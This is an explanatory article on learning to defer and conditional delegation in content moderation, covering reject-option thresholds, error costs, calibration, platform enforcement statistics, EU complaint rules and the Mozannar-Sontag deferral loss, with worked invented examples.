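# Learning to defer and conditional delegation in content moderation

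## How moderation decisions are divided between models and reviewers

In content moderation, an online platform decides whether each post, comment, image or video from its users may stay up under its rules. On the forums of the 2000s, human reviewers could read every exchange. Large platforms now receive far more than any staff could read, so they train machine-learning models to estimate whether an item breaks a rule. Reviewers, who may be paid moderators or community volunteers, still do part of the work.

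Someone has to decide which items the model handles and which go to reviewers. A platform can let the model act when its estimate is very high or very low and send the remaining items to reviewers. It can also train a rule on the mistakes of both the model and the reviewers, or make the rule depend on how many items are already waiting for review. Alternatively, people can specify in advance the kinds of items on which the model may act alone. All these rules use much the same underlying system.

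### One comment through the pipeline

Suppose someone comments "Someone should teach that referee a lesson" under a football video. This could be a threat or a grumble. A model gives the comment a model score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that it breaks the rules. Suppose the platform removes everything that scores 0.95 or above, leaves up everything below 0.30, and defers the rest, which means passing it from the model to a reviewer, who decides what to do. If this comment scores 0.62, it goes into a review queue. Where the cut-offs should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as the next section explains.

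*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes fixed cut-offs of this sort as typical of existing practice. It separates three decisions. Classification determines whether an item is up or down for now, admission determines whether a reviewer should see it, and scheduling determines which waiting item a free reviewer sees next. The distinction matters for the referee comment because the platform must either show or hide it while it waits for review. If the comment is a threat and the platform leaves it up, people keep reading it until a reviewer gets to it, whereas hiding a mere grumble silences an innocent user during the wait.

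Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, described the review side as it then worked at Facebook, where they were employed. The model was not the only way in: a user's report also created a review job, and two users who reported the same post at different times created two jobs. Facebook sorted jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. A reviewer could call the item benign, pass it to another reviewer or act against it, and a job took anything from a few seconds to many minutes. (They built a simulator to study how such queues fill, a matter for a later section.)

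Large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post, have since added a layer to moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which small, fast models screen every item and a language model handles only ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm, because running it on everything is often too slow and expensive. An item may therefore pass from one model to another before any person sees it.

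The reviewer's decisions then become training data. The platform therefore learns the true label only for items it sent to review, a problem known as selective labels. This means the rule that divides the work also affects what the model can learn. For example, if the model gives a newly coined insult a score of 0.05, the automatic rule leaves it up without review, and the platform gets no label to correct the model unless a user reports the insult.

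### Two errors, and why accuracy hides them

A moderation error is either a wrongful removal, which takes down an item that breaks no rule (a false positive), or a missed harm, which leaves up an item that breaks one (a false negative). How often each occurs depends heavily on how rare violations are. In CivilComments, a public collection of online comments for training and testing toxicity models, about 2.5% of comments are toxic, though the exact share depends on how many annotators have to agree before a comment counts as toxic.

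The table keeps that 2.5% and invents everything else. A model judges 10,000 comments, and the platform removes whatever it flags.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 180 | 70 (missed harm) | 250 |
| Breaks no rule | 120 (wrongful removal) | 9,630 | 9,750 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is (180 + 9,630) / 10,000, or 98.1%. This is only slightly better than the 97.5% that a model would score by never flagging anything. If a looser cut-off lets the model catch 225 of the 250 toxic comments but also makes it flag 475 harmless ones, accuracy drops to 95%. That is lower than if the model flagged nothing, although the platform now catches 90% of the toxic comments. There are so many easy, harmless comments that they largely determine accuracy and obscure what moderators care about.

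Two other measures, precision and recall, leave out the acceptable items that the model correctly leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags, here 180 of 250, or 72%. Loosening the cut-off as above raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to about 32%. No single percentage can show which of the two models is better, because that depends on how harmful it is to flag an acceptable item compared with missing one that breaks the rules.

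Precision also belongs to the model and the traffic together. Write *p* for the share of items that break the rules, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless items that the model flags by mistake. Then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the table, *f* is 120 / 9,750, or about 1.2%. If the same model ran unchanged in a place where only 0.1% of items break the rules, its precision would fall from 60% to about 5.5%, so roughly 17 of every 18 removals would be wrongful.

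Coverage is the share (or number) of items on which the automatic rule acts. If the cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.95 send 500 of the 10,000 comments to reviewers, coverage is 95%. The error rate on the automated items is hard to interpret without knowing coverage, because a platform can usually lower that rate by sending more of the hard items to reviewers.

### Calibration and distribution shift

Automatically removing every item scored above 0.95 makes sense only if at least 95% of those items break the rules. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 break the rules. If only 70% of the items a model scores at 0.95 are violations, it will remove far more harmless posts than the platform intended, without human review.

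Besides being calibrated, a useful model has to give rule-breaking items higher scores than harmless ones. A model that gave every CivilComments comment a score of 0.025 would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores would not distinguish death threats from harmless comments. A model can also be calibrated across all items but miscalibrated for some groups of them, for instance if its scores are too high for one dialect and too low for another.

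A model can lose its calibration through distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. Sometimes only the share of violations changes. If a calibrated model gives an item a score of 0.8, the odds that it breaks the rules are 4 to 1. If the share of violations in the traffic then halves from 2.5% to 1.25%, and violations and harmless items otherwise look the same as before, those odds roughly halve too, and the true probability behind a score of 0.8 falls to about 66%. A platform that knows the new share can correct for this. Correction is harder when the content itself changes, as with the new slang and coded hate speech that Kath and colleagues give as reasons why older models become outdated. Scores on such items can be wrong by any amount in either direction, and a score that is wrongly low can go unnoticed because it keeps the item from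 being sent to a reviewer.

### Advice, deferral and delegation

People use phrases like "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements that divide the work quite differently.

In the advisory arrangement, the model provides a score or an explanation for every item, and a person makes every decision. Lykouris and Weng call this augmentation and cite bail decisions and the screening of calls to child-maltreatment hotlines as examples. A reviewer would see the referee comment with the model's score of 0.62 and then decide what to do. The main worry is that people can follow the advice too readily or ignore it when it is right. The arrangement also saves little labour, because somebody still has to look at every item.

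With deferral, the platform applies a rule to each item as it arrives and sends some items to a reviewer. Nobody reviews the rest. In learning to defer, the platform trains that rule on data about the errors of both the model and the reviewers. The danger is that the model's mistakes on unreviewed items go uncorrected. For example, if the model is badly wrong about a comment and scores it 0.02, a rule based on scores alone will not send that comment to a reviewer.

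In conditional delegation, people instead specify before deployment which kinds of item the model's decisions will apply to. The volunteers who run a football forum might check the model's past decisions on comments that contain a particular slur, find them reliable, and let the model remove such comments by itself. A set of items like this, defined by a keyword or some other feature, is called a trustworthy region. The referee comment doesn't contain the slur, so the volunteers review it whatever score the model gives it. If the volunteers misjudge the region, the model will act on comments that it should have left to them. A later section covers experiments on how well people choose regions.

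Evidence about deferral, conditional delegation and advice should be read separately, because a finding that people over-trust a model's advice has little bearing on a deferral system in which the reviewer never sees the model's score. All three aim at complementary performance, where people and model together do better than either alone, but they can fall short of it for unrelated reasons. Real systems also combine them. In the pipeline that Kath and colleagues describe, a language model summarises long threads for the reviewer who receives a flagged item, so advice follows deferral.

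### What the platforms report

The often-quoted figures for Facebook, 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, date from the second quarter of 2023. They are old but still convey the scale. They work out to four million posts per reviewer per month, or about seven per second over a 160-hour working month.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the share of content removed incorrectly as less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. The two figures cover different periods, but they differ mostly because the first divides mistakes by enforcement actions and the second divides them by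 everything posted. With so many posts, a small percentage can still be a large number of mistakes, since 0.1% of even 100 billion items is 100 million.

Missed harm is harder to measure because most content that stays up has no labels. Meta instead reports prevalence, which Makhijani and colleagues define as the fraction of views that go to content violating a standard. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. The figure for violent and graphic content had risen from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier because of real-world events. Prevalence weights content by views, so it cannot be substituted directly for *p* in the formula above. It also depends on who labels the sample. In late 2025, Instagram's figure for nudity appeared to rise after Meta changed how it trained and organised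 reviewers. Meta has said that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports.

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to the trade news site Social Media Today, which cites TikTok's latest EU transparency report. The percentage is a share of removals, so it differs from coverage, which would also count everything the system left up. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct". If that rate held into 2026, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in those six months would be wrongful. TikTok (2025) had earlier claimed 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. I would not infer a trend from these figures, because accuracy and precision are different measures and the near-fourfold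 increase in removals in one year may partly reflect a change in what TikTok counts.

According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), TikTok has 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down about 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, although it added 64 in the latest half-year.

Meta announced a similar shift in March 2026, saying that over the next few years it will deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on the outside vendors who supply reviewers (Meta, 2026). In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. (A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.) *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only where the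 system consistently does better than current methods. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. This looks more like delegation than deferral, because Meta decides in advance which kinds of decision stay with people, regardless of the model's confidence score.

Outsiders cannot yet check these results. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possible gains but urged Meta to publish its test results and warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. heise online, in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, relays a Financial Times report that some staff have complained that the rollout is too fast and that language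 models have blocked harmless content. In November 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarised similar complaints to the Guardian, especially about languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes than reviewers on average and still do much worse on some items, which a good deferral rule would need to identify.

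### Human involvement in complaints under EU law

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law regulating online platforms, requires platforms to handle complaints against their moderation decisions. Paragraph 6, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires decisions on these complaints to be made under "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated systems alone. The paragraph applies only to complaints, so it does not stop a platform from initially removing an item without human review.

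The most natural reading of the supervision requirement is that a person examines each complaint. But a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law forum, argued that the word "supervision" seems to allow a higher-level role, in which staff oversee the process without examining every case. The difference in workload depends on how many users complain. If uploaders contested 5% of TikTok's automated EU removals (an invented rate), they would file about 4.9 million complaints in six months, or about ten per moderator per working day, on top of the moderators' other work.

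The European Commission has been examining whether users can complain effectively about moderation decisions. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging these decisions do not comply with the Digital Services Act.

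## Thresholds set by the costs of wrongful removal and missed harm

### Chow's reject option

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was designing machines to read the numerals printed on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise sometimes left a character ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject it instead of guessing. In his paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), he assigned a loss to each possible outcome. The loss had to be higher for an error than for a rejection, and higher for a rejection than for a correct reading. Different errors could also have different losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The best machine makes the decision with the lowest expected loss, given the signal it received.

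Chow returned to the problem in 1970 with simpler costs, giving every error the same cost and every rejection the same cost (Hu, 2011, *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*). Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss of acting on the most likely label is then the probability that the label is wrong, so the machine should reject whenever that probability is above *c*, which is known as Chow's rule. With two classes, the machine rejects when the probability of the first class lies between *c* and 1 − *c* (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If *c* is 0.2, this band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The band is always centred on 0.5, and it vanishes once *c* passes 0.5, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

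In moderation, rejecting an item means deferring it to a reviewer. The symmetrical rejection band is rarely appropriate, because wrongly removing an item and missing a harmful one are seldom equally bad.

### The expected loss of each decision

Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful removal, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *R* the cost of a review. Here *p* is the model score of a single item (in the formula for precision it was the share of violations in all traffic). Assume for now that the score is the true probability of a violation, that the reviewer is always right and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected losses are then:

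- remove: (1 − *p*)*W*
- keep: *pM*
- review: *R*

If no reviewer is available, the platform should remove the item when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, or equivalently when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a reviewer is available, keeping the item has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* is below *R* / *M*, and removing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* is above 1 − *R* / *W*. The platform should defer items between these two thresholds. Hu gives the same thresholds and a limit on the cost of review: if *R* exceeds *WM* / (*W* + *M*), the platform should defer nothing. That limit is the expected loss at the score where removing and keeping are equally bad, which is where a reviewer can help most.

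In an invented example, a wrongful removal costs 1, a missed harm costs 4 and a review costs 0.3. Without reviewers, the model should remove everything that scores above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. With a perfect reviewer, the platform should keep items that score below 0.3/4 = 0.075, remove items that score above 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 and defer the rest. Review would be worthwhile for some items as long as it cost less than 0.8.

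Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share *a* of harmful items and removes a share *b* of harmless ones, the expected loss of a review becomes

*R* + *paM* + (1 − *p*)*bW*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewer misses 20% of harmful items and removes 5% of harmless ones. The loss from review is then 0.3 + 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.35 + 0.75*p*. Keeping the item gives the same loss as review when 4*p* = 0.35 + 0.75*p*, at a score of about 0.108. Removing it gives the same loss as review when 1 − *p* = 0.35 + 0.75*p*, at about 0.371. The table shows the losses at a few scores, including 0.62, the model's score for the comment about the referee.

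| Score | Remove | Keep | Perfect reviewer | Imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.48 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Neither band is centred on 0.5. The imperfect reviewer's band does not contain 0.5 at all, so a platform with these costs should not send that reviewer the items about which the model is most uncertain. With a perfect reviewer, the previous section's cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.95 would be right only if a wrongful removal were six times as bad as a missed harm.

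The band also depends on how accurate the reviewer is. The referee comment should go to review if the reviewer is perfect, but with the imperfect reviewer, automatic removal has a lower cost. Most of the difference comes from the harmful items that the imperfect reviewer lets through, each of which has a cost of 4. If that reviewer's only errors were wrongful removals, the upper edge of the band would be 0.684 instead of 0.371. Better reviewers therefore justify sending more items to review, and by this arithmetic a platform that cuts reviewer training should also automate more.

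With the imperfect reviewer, the platform automatically removes an item that scores 0.4, even though there is a 60% chance that it breaks no rule. This is because a missed harm counts as four times as bad as a wrongful removal. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable would have to reject either that ratio or the assumption that the costs can be added together.

### What the threshold rule takes for granted

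The derivation treats the model score as a true probability, but it needs slightly less than that. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a rule with a cut-off at 0.8 treats scores of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. With the perfect reviewer, the scores only have to put items on the correct side of 0.075 and 0.70. The lower cut-off is harder to get right because the platform has to distinguish a 5% chance of a violation from a 10% chance. If items that the model scores at 0.05 actually break the rules 12% of the time, keeping one has an expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.3 for reviewing it.

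This premise is harder to meet with new material. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) trained three hate-speech classifiers on a collection of tweets and calibrated the two neural networks. They then found the confidence threshold that gave each model the highest total value, with penalties for errors and reviews based on a user survey. The best thresholds for test tweets from the same collection sent 20% to 32% of them to review. The best thresholds for tweets from a similar but separate collection sent at least 98%, because the models made so many confident mistakes on them that almost nothing was worth automating. A platform that had no labels for the new tweets could have kept its old threshold without noticing that it was no longer suitable.

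Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish abstaining because an item is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. To catch new slurs that the model scores too low, a platform needs a separate novelty test or a random sample of items to check.

A platform cannot use the scores alone to check whether they are calibrated. If they are, it can estimate its wrongful removals without labelling anything. For example, 1,000 removed items with an average score of 0.9 should include about 100 wrongful removals. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell used this property in a 1972 paper to estimate error rates from unlabelled data, but the method gave rates that were too low when they had to estimate the model's parameters from a limited sample.

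The rule also assigns the same cost to every review, although some reviews take far longer than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by item, and the losses are compared as before. With the same invented error costs and perfect reviewer, the band runs from 0.025 to 0.90 for a short comment that costs 0.1 to review, and from 0.175 to 0.30 for a long video that costs 0.7. The platform has to predict the cost before anyone opens the item. A video's length is easy to determine, but the amount of context a reviewer will need is harder to predict.

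The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every item. Suppose the same reviewer receives posts in a dialect they barely know, and on these posts misses 60% of violations and removes 20% of harmless items. At a score of 0.2, review has an expected loss of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for either automatic decision, so no post of this kind should go to this reviewer. A single band based on the reviewer's average accuracy would still send them many of these posts. The next section covers rules that account for how reviewer accuracy varies by item.

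A platform that cannot put a price on review can instead set a maximum error rate for its automated decisions and automate as many as it can within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that the best policy is still a threshold on expected loss, with a fixed chance of automating items that fall exactly on it. But if the limit applies to a weighted total of both kinds of error, the platform still has to decide how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed harm.

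### How users value right and wrong decisions

One way to find the costs is to ask people. Lammerts and colleagues had users rate the decisions of a fictional platform called SocialNet. After a pilot with 24 people, the researchers recruited 136 others through Prolific, a site for online studies, and assigned half to each of two rating scales. Participants saw 40 tweets, 20 hateful and 20 not, and answered eight sets of questions about each of five kinds of decision. They said whether they thought the post was hateful, whether they agreed with SocialNet's decision, and how strongly.

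The researchers wanted to know how many times worse one decision was than another, but an ordinary agree/disagree scale gives only their order. They had half the sample use magnitude estimation, in which people answer with any positive number and double it for something they feel twice as strongly about. They then divided each person's answers by that person's largest answer and multiplied by 100. The other half used a scale from 1 to 100. In the table, negative values mean disagreement with the decision. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

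| SocialNet's decision | Magnitude estimation | 1–100 scale | Alpha (magnitude estimation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a hateful post | 18.15 | 77.00 | 0.07 |
| Leaves a harmless post alone | 36.32 | 86.31 | 0.10 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 | −51.00 | 0.39 |
| Misses a hateful post | −28.08 | −62.43 | 0.92 |
| Defers to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 | −0.31 |

Participants rated missed hate speech as worse than a false flag on both scales, by a factor of about 1.7 with magnitude estimation and 1.2 on the other. Contrary to these ratings, Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather tolerate hate speech than see an innocent user punished. They cite Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

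Which error is worse also depends on whether correct decisions count. The threshold depends on the gap in value between getting an item right and getting it wrong, which is about 53 for a harmless post (36.32 + 16.69) and about 46 for a hateful one (18.15 + 28.08). If correct decisions count, a false flag is therefore slightly worse than missed hate, and a model without reviewers should flag posts that score above 0.53. If they don't count, missed hate is worse and the cut-off drops to 0.37. I would put little weight on the first calculation because the participants barely agreed with one another about the value of correct decisions.

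When the researchers included credit for correct decisions, the best policy for nearly every model was to accept all its decisions and defer nothing. This seems to result largely from how they assigned the credit. A correct machine decision earned up to 36 points, while a deferral earned −4.82 for the wait and nothing for the moderator's eventual decision. If a perfect reviewer received the same credit for a correct decision, the researchers' figures would give a deferral band from about 0.10 to 0.91. Their other analysis, which penalised errors without rewarding correct decisions, produced the deferral rates reported above. It also changed which model looked best, with one of the neural networks delivering the most value although it was slightly less accurate than the other two models.

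There are further reasons not to copy these numbers into a moderation system. "Flagging" a post meant ranking it lower in the feed, so nobody in the main study rated an actual wrongful removal. The pilot had described removal, but agreement was low and the researchers changed the wording. Deferral meant that the post stayed visible for up to 24 hours while it waited for a moderator. The value of −4.82 for deferral therefore reflects how users feel about waiting, and leaves out the moderator's wages and the distress of reading such posts. Participants also answered as ordinary readers, not as the post's author or the person it attacks, who have the most at stake.

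Ratings of false flags also varied with participants' nationality, language and ethnicity (p-values between 0.02 and 0.04). This evidence is weak, because the researchers ran 30 comparisons on a small sample, and one or two would look significant by chance. But if the differences are real, a global platform that uses one set of costs is applying some groups' values to everyone.

### Severity and audience

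An average cost for missed harm hides large differences between violations. Suppose two comments each have a 10% chance of breaking a rule, and a review costs 0.3 (all costs here are invented). One comment is probably harmless but might be spam, with a missed-harm cost of 0.5. Keeping it has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the cost of a review. The other might be a credible threat, with a missed-harm cost of 50. Keeping it has an expected loss of 5, so a review is worthwhile. A single score for "breaks the rules" cannot distinguish the two cases, so the platform needs a score for each kind of violation.

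Unlike severity, which changes which posts should come down, audience size mainly changes whether a person should make the decision. A threat that 10,000 people will see usually does more damage than one that ten people will see, but wrongly removing a popular post also deprives more people of it. Suppose both costs grow in proportion to expected views. With ten times the usual audience, the invented costs of 1 and 4 become 10 and 40. Without reviewers, the cut-off for removal stays at 0.2 because the ratio has not changed. With a perfect reviewer, the review band widens from 0.075–0.70 to 0.0075–0.97 because a review still costs only 0.3. For a post with a tenth of the usual audience, review is never worth its cost.

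Only future views count, since a review cannot undo harm that has already happened. If a post gets most of its views in the first three hours, reviewing it the next day prevents little harm, however severe the violation. The platform therefore has to forecast how many people will see a post after the review, and it will sometimes fail to predict that an obscure post is about to spread. The same forecasts help rank items when reviewers cannot get through the whole band, as a later section explains.

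### Whether speech and harm share a scale

These calculations assume that a wrongful removal can be weighed against a missed harm. A critic may reply that they are different kinds of wrong. Removing a lawful political post interferes with someone's freedom to speak, while leaving up a threat exposes someone else to fear, and there is no obvious unit for measuring the second as four times as bad as the first. The two wrongs also affect different people, and it is not clear that protecting one person makes up for silencing another.

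The usual answer is that a platform cannot avoid comparing the costs of wrongful removal and missed harm. If it removes everything above a cut-off *t* without review, it acts as if a wrongful removal were *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed harm. A cut-off of 0.95 implies a ratio of 19 to 1, and Blackstone's ratio of 10 to 1 would imply a cut-off of about 0.91. If the platform states its ratio, other people can at least dispute it.

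That answer shows that the platform's choice has consequences, but it does not show that any particular ratio is justified. The ratio can also be hard to infer from a platform's decisions. Hu shows that when errors and rejections can each have several costs, different sets of costs can produce identical decisions. In the invented example, an outsider who saw the band from 0.108 to 0.371 and assumed a perfect reviewer would infer that the platform considers a missed harm 5.8 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The true ratio is 4, and the difference comes from the reviewer's mistakes.

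The platform may not need an exact ratio. Suppose people agree only that a missed harm is between 2 and 10 times as bad as a wrongful removal. With a review cost of 0.3 and a perfect reviewer, they would all keep items below 0.03, defer items between 0.15 and 0.70, and remove items above 0.70. They would disagree only about whether to keep or review items between 0.03 and 0.15, and reviewing those is the cautious choice if there is time. With less accurate reviewers, they would disagree about more items, because the upper edge of the review band would also depend on the ratio.

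It may also help to ask how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent each kind of error. With the invented costs, the platform should be willing to do about 13 reviews to prevent one missed harm and about three to prevent one wrongful removal. Experienced moderators could probably say whether 13 is too few for a death threat, even if they could not say how many units of harm a threat causes. Their answers would partly reflect how busy they are, so it would be worth asking again after staffing changes.

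When nobody can supply the costs of errors, Hu prefers a method that doesn't need them. It picks the decisions that carry the most information about the true labels, and he argues that this strikes a reasonable balance even when one class is very rare. But that balance depends on how common violations are and how well the model separates them from other content, neither of which has much to do with how badly a threat hurts its target.

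None of these replies fully resolves the worry about who bears the errors. A platform can minimise its total cost even if most of the posts it wrongly removes are by speakers of one dialect. It could set a separate limit on wrongful removals for each group and accept a higher total cost. To enforce those limits, it would have to estimate how often it wrongly removes each group's posts by reviewing a sample of the removals it now makes automatically.

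## Learning to defer by comparing the model with the reviewer

Reviewers are better at some kinds of items than others, so a platform can benefit from estimating whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right about each item. Learning to defer trains the deferral rule to make that comparison.

### The objective and the best rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave learning to defer its name and its objective. Each training item has a true label, a prediction from the model and a decision from the reviewer. Let *s* be 1 if the system defers the item and 0 if the model keeps it. Training looks for the model and the deferral rule that together minimise

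*L* = Σ [(1 − *s*) × (model's loss on the item) + *s* × (reviewer's loss on the item)],

summed over all items. Whoever decides an item supplies its loss, and the other's mistakes on it don't count. The platform can adjust the model and the rule, but the objective takes the reviewer as given. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every item, deferral has a constant cost and the objective reduces to the one behind Chow's rule.

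The best rule is easiest to derive with 0-1 loss, which charges 1 for any mistake and 0 for a correct decision. Suppose the model score *p* is calibrated. The model chooses the likelier label, so it is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer decides an item like this one correctly. The expected loss is 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*) if the model keeps the item and 1 − *q* if the system defers it. The total is a sum over items, and the choice for one item doesn't change the loss on another, so the platform minimises the total by taking the smaller loss each time. It should therefore defer when

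*q* > max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule has a lower expected loss. The comment about the referee, with its score of 0.62, should go to a reviewer who is right about 80% of such comments, but not to one who is right about 55% of them. If each review counts as *c* mistakes, a comment should go to the reviewer only when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *c*.

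A reviewer can beat the model even if the model makes perfect use of the text, because the reviewer may also see the thread, the video under discussion or the user's earlier posts. This makes deferral harder, because the rule must predict from the text alone when that extra information will help.

### An example with three kinds of comment

In this invented example, a platform receives 100 comments of each of three kinds and can defer 100 of the 300. The model's confidence is calibrated, so it is 98% for the spam, 70% for the dialect posts and 80% for the replies.

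| Kind of comment | Model right | Reviewer right | Change if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied spam | 98 | 97 | −1 |
| Posts in a regional dialect | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Replies that depend on the thread | 80 | 95 | +15 |

If the model decides everything, it gets 248 comments right. If the platform defers the comments the model is least confident about, it sends the dialect posts to review and gets 98 + 60 + 80 = 238 right. It pays for 100 reviews and makes ten more mistakes than it would with no review. If it defers the replies instead, it gets 98 + 70 + 95 = 263 right. Reviewers working alone would get 252 right, so deferring the replies also achieves complementary performance.

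The threshold fails here because it does not account for the reviewers finding the dialect posts, which are hard for the model, even harder. Better calibration would not fix this, because the model's confidence is already accurate. More review capacity would not change the best policy either, because the reviewers are worse than the model at both of the other kinds of post.

Madras and colleagues tested this situation with real records and simulated decision-makers. In one dataset, the task was to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its predictions for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. A deferral rule trained on the decision-maker's errors sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations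 were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. A rule based only on the model's score could not have adapted in this way, because defendants of different ages can have the same score.

### Unequal costs

Accuracy is the wrong thing to compare when a missed harm is worse than a wrongful removal. The previous section's formula for an imperfect reviewer used a fixed share *a* of harmful items missed and a fixed share *b* of harmless ones removed. Learning to defer lets both shares vary with the item, so the platform should defer when

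*R* + *pa*(*x*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*b*(*x*)*W* < min[(1 − *p*)*W*, *pM*],

where *x* stands for whatever the system knows about the item.

Suppose the invented costs are the same as before, 1 for a wrongful removal, 4 for a missed harm and 0.3 for a review, and 100 comments each score 0.3. About 30 of them break the rules. Removing all 100 costs 70 and keeping them all costs 120, so the model should remove them. Suppose also that two reviewers each judge 80 of the 100 correctly. The first makes 20 wrongful removals and no other mistakes, for a total cost of 30 + 20 = 50. The second misses 20 violations, for a total cost of 30 + 80 = 110. The platform should defer these comments to the first reviewer and not to the second, even though they are equally accurate. It therefore has to record which kind of mistake each reviewer makes.

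### Training the model and the rule together

The most direct way to apply the rule is to train one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then compare their estimates. With enough data and flexible enough models, this leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag proposed training both at once by adding "defer" to the labels the model can choose.

For moderation, the model would have three outputs: remove, keep and defer. A function called softmax converts them into positive numbers *z* that sum to 1, and the system takes whichever action has the largest. For an item with true label *y*, the training loss is

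−log *z*(*y*) − *C* log *z*(defer),

where *C* is 1 if the reviewer decided this item correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for putting weight on the true label. The second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only on items that the reviewer got right. Mozannar and Sontag need this stand-in, or surrogate, because the 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 and gives a training algorithm no slope to follow.

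Minimising the surrogate leads to the right decisions, which can be checked by averaging it over many items with the same *p* and *q*:

−*p* log *z*(remove) − (1 − *p*) log *z*(keep) − *q* log *z*(defer).

A weighted sum of logarithms like this is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1 + *q*, so the best outputs are *p*/(1 + *q*), (1 − *p*)/(1 + *q*) and *q*/(1 + *q*). The "defer" output is largest exactly when *q* exceeds both *p* and 1 − *p*, which is the rule derived above. For a reply that the model rates as 80% likely to break the rules and that reviewers get right 95% of the time, the outputs are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, so the system defers.

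A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises the loss the platform cares about. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. With a restricted model, a consistent surrogate can still lead to poor decisions, even when some model in the restricted family would make no mistakes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that several extensions of Mozannar and Sontag's loss have this problem, and is part of a line of work on losses whose guarantees also cover restricted models.

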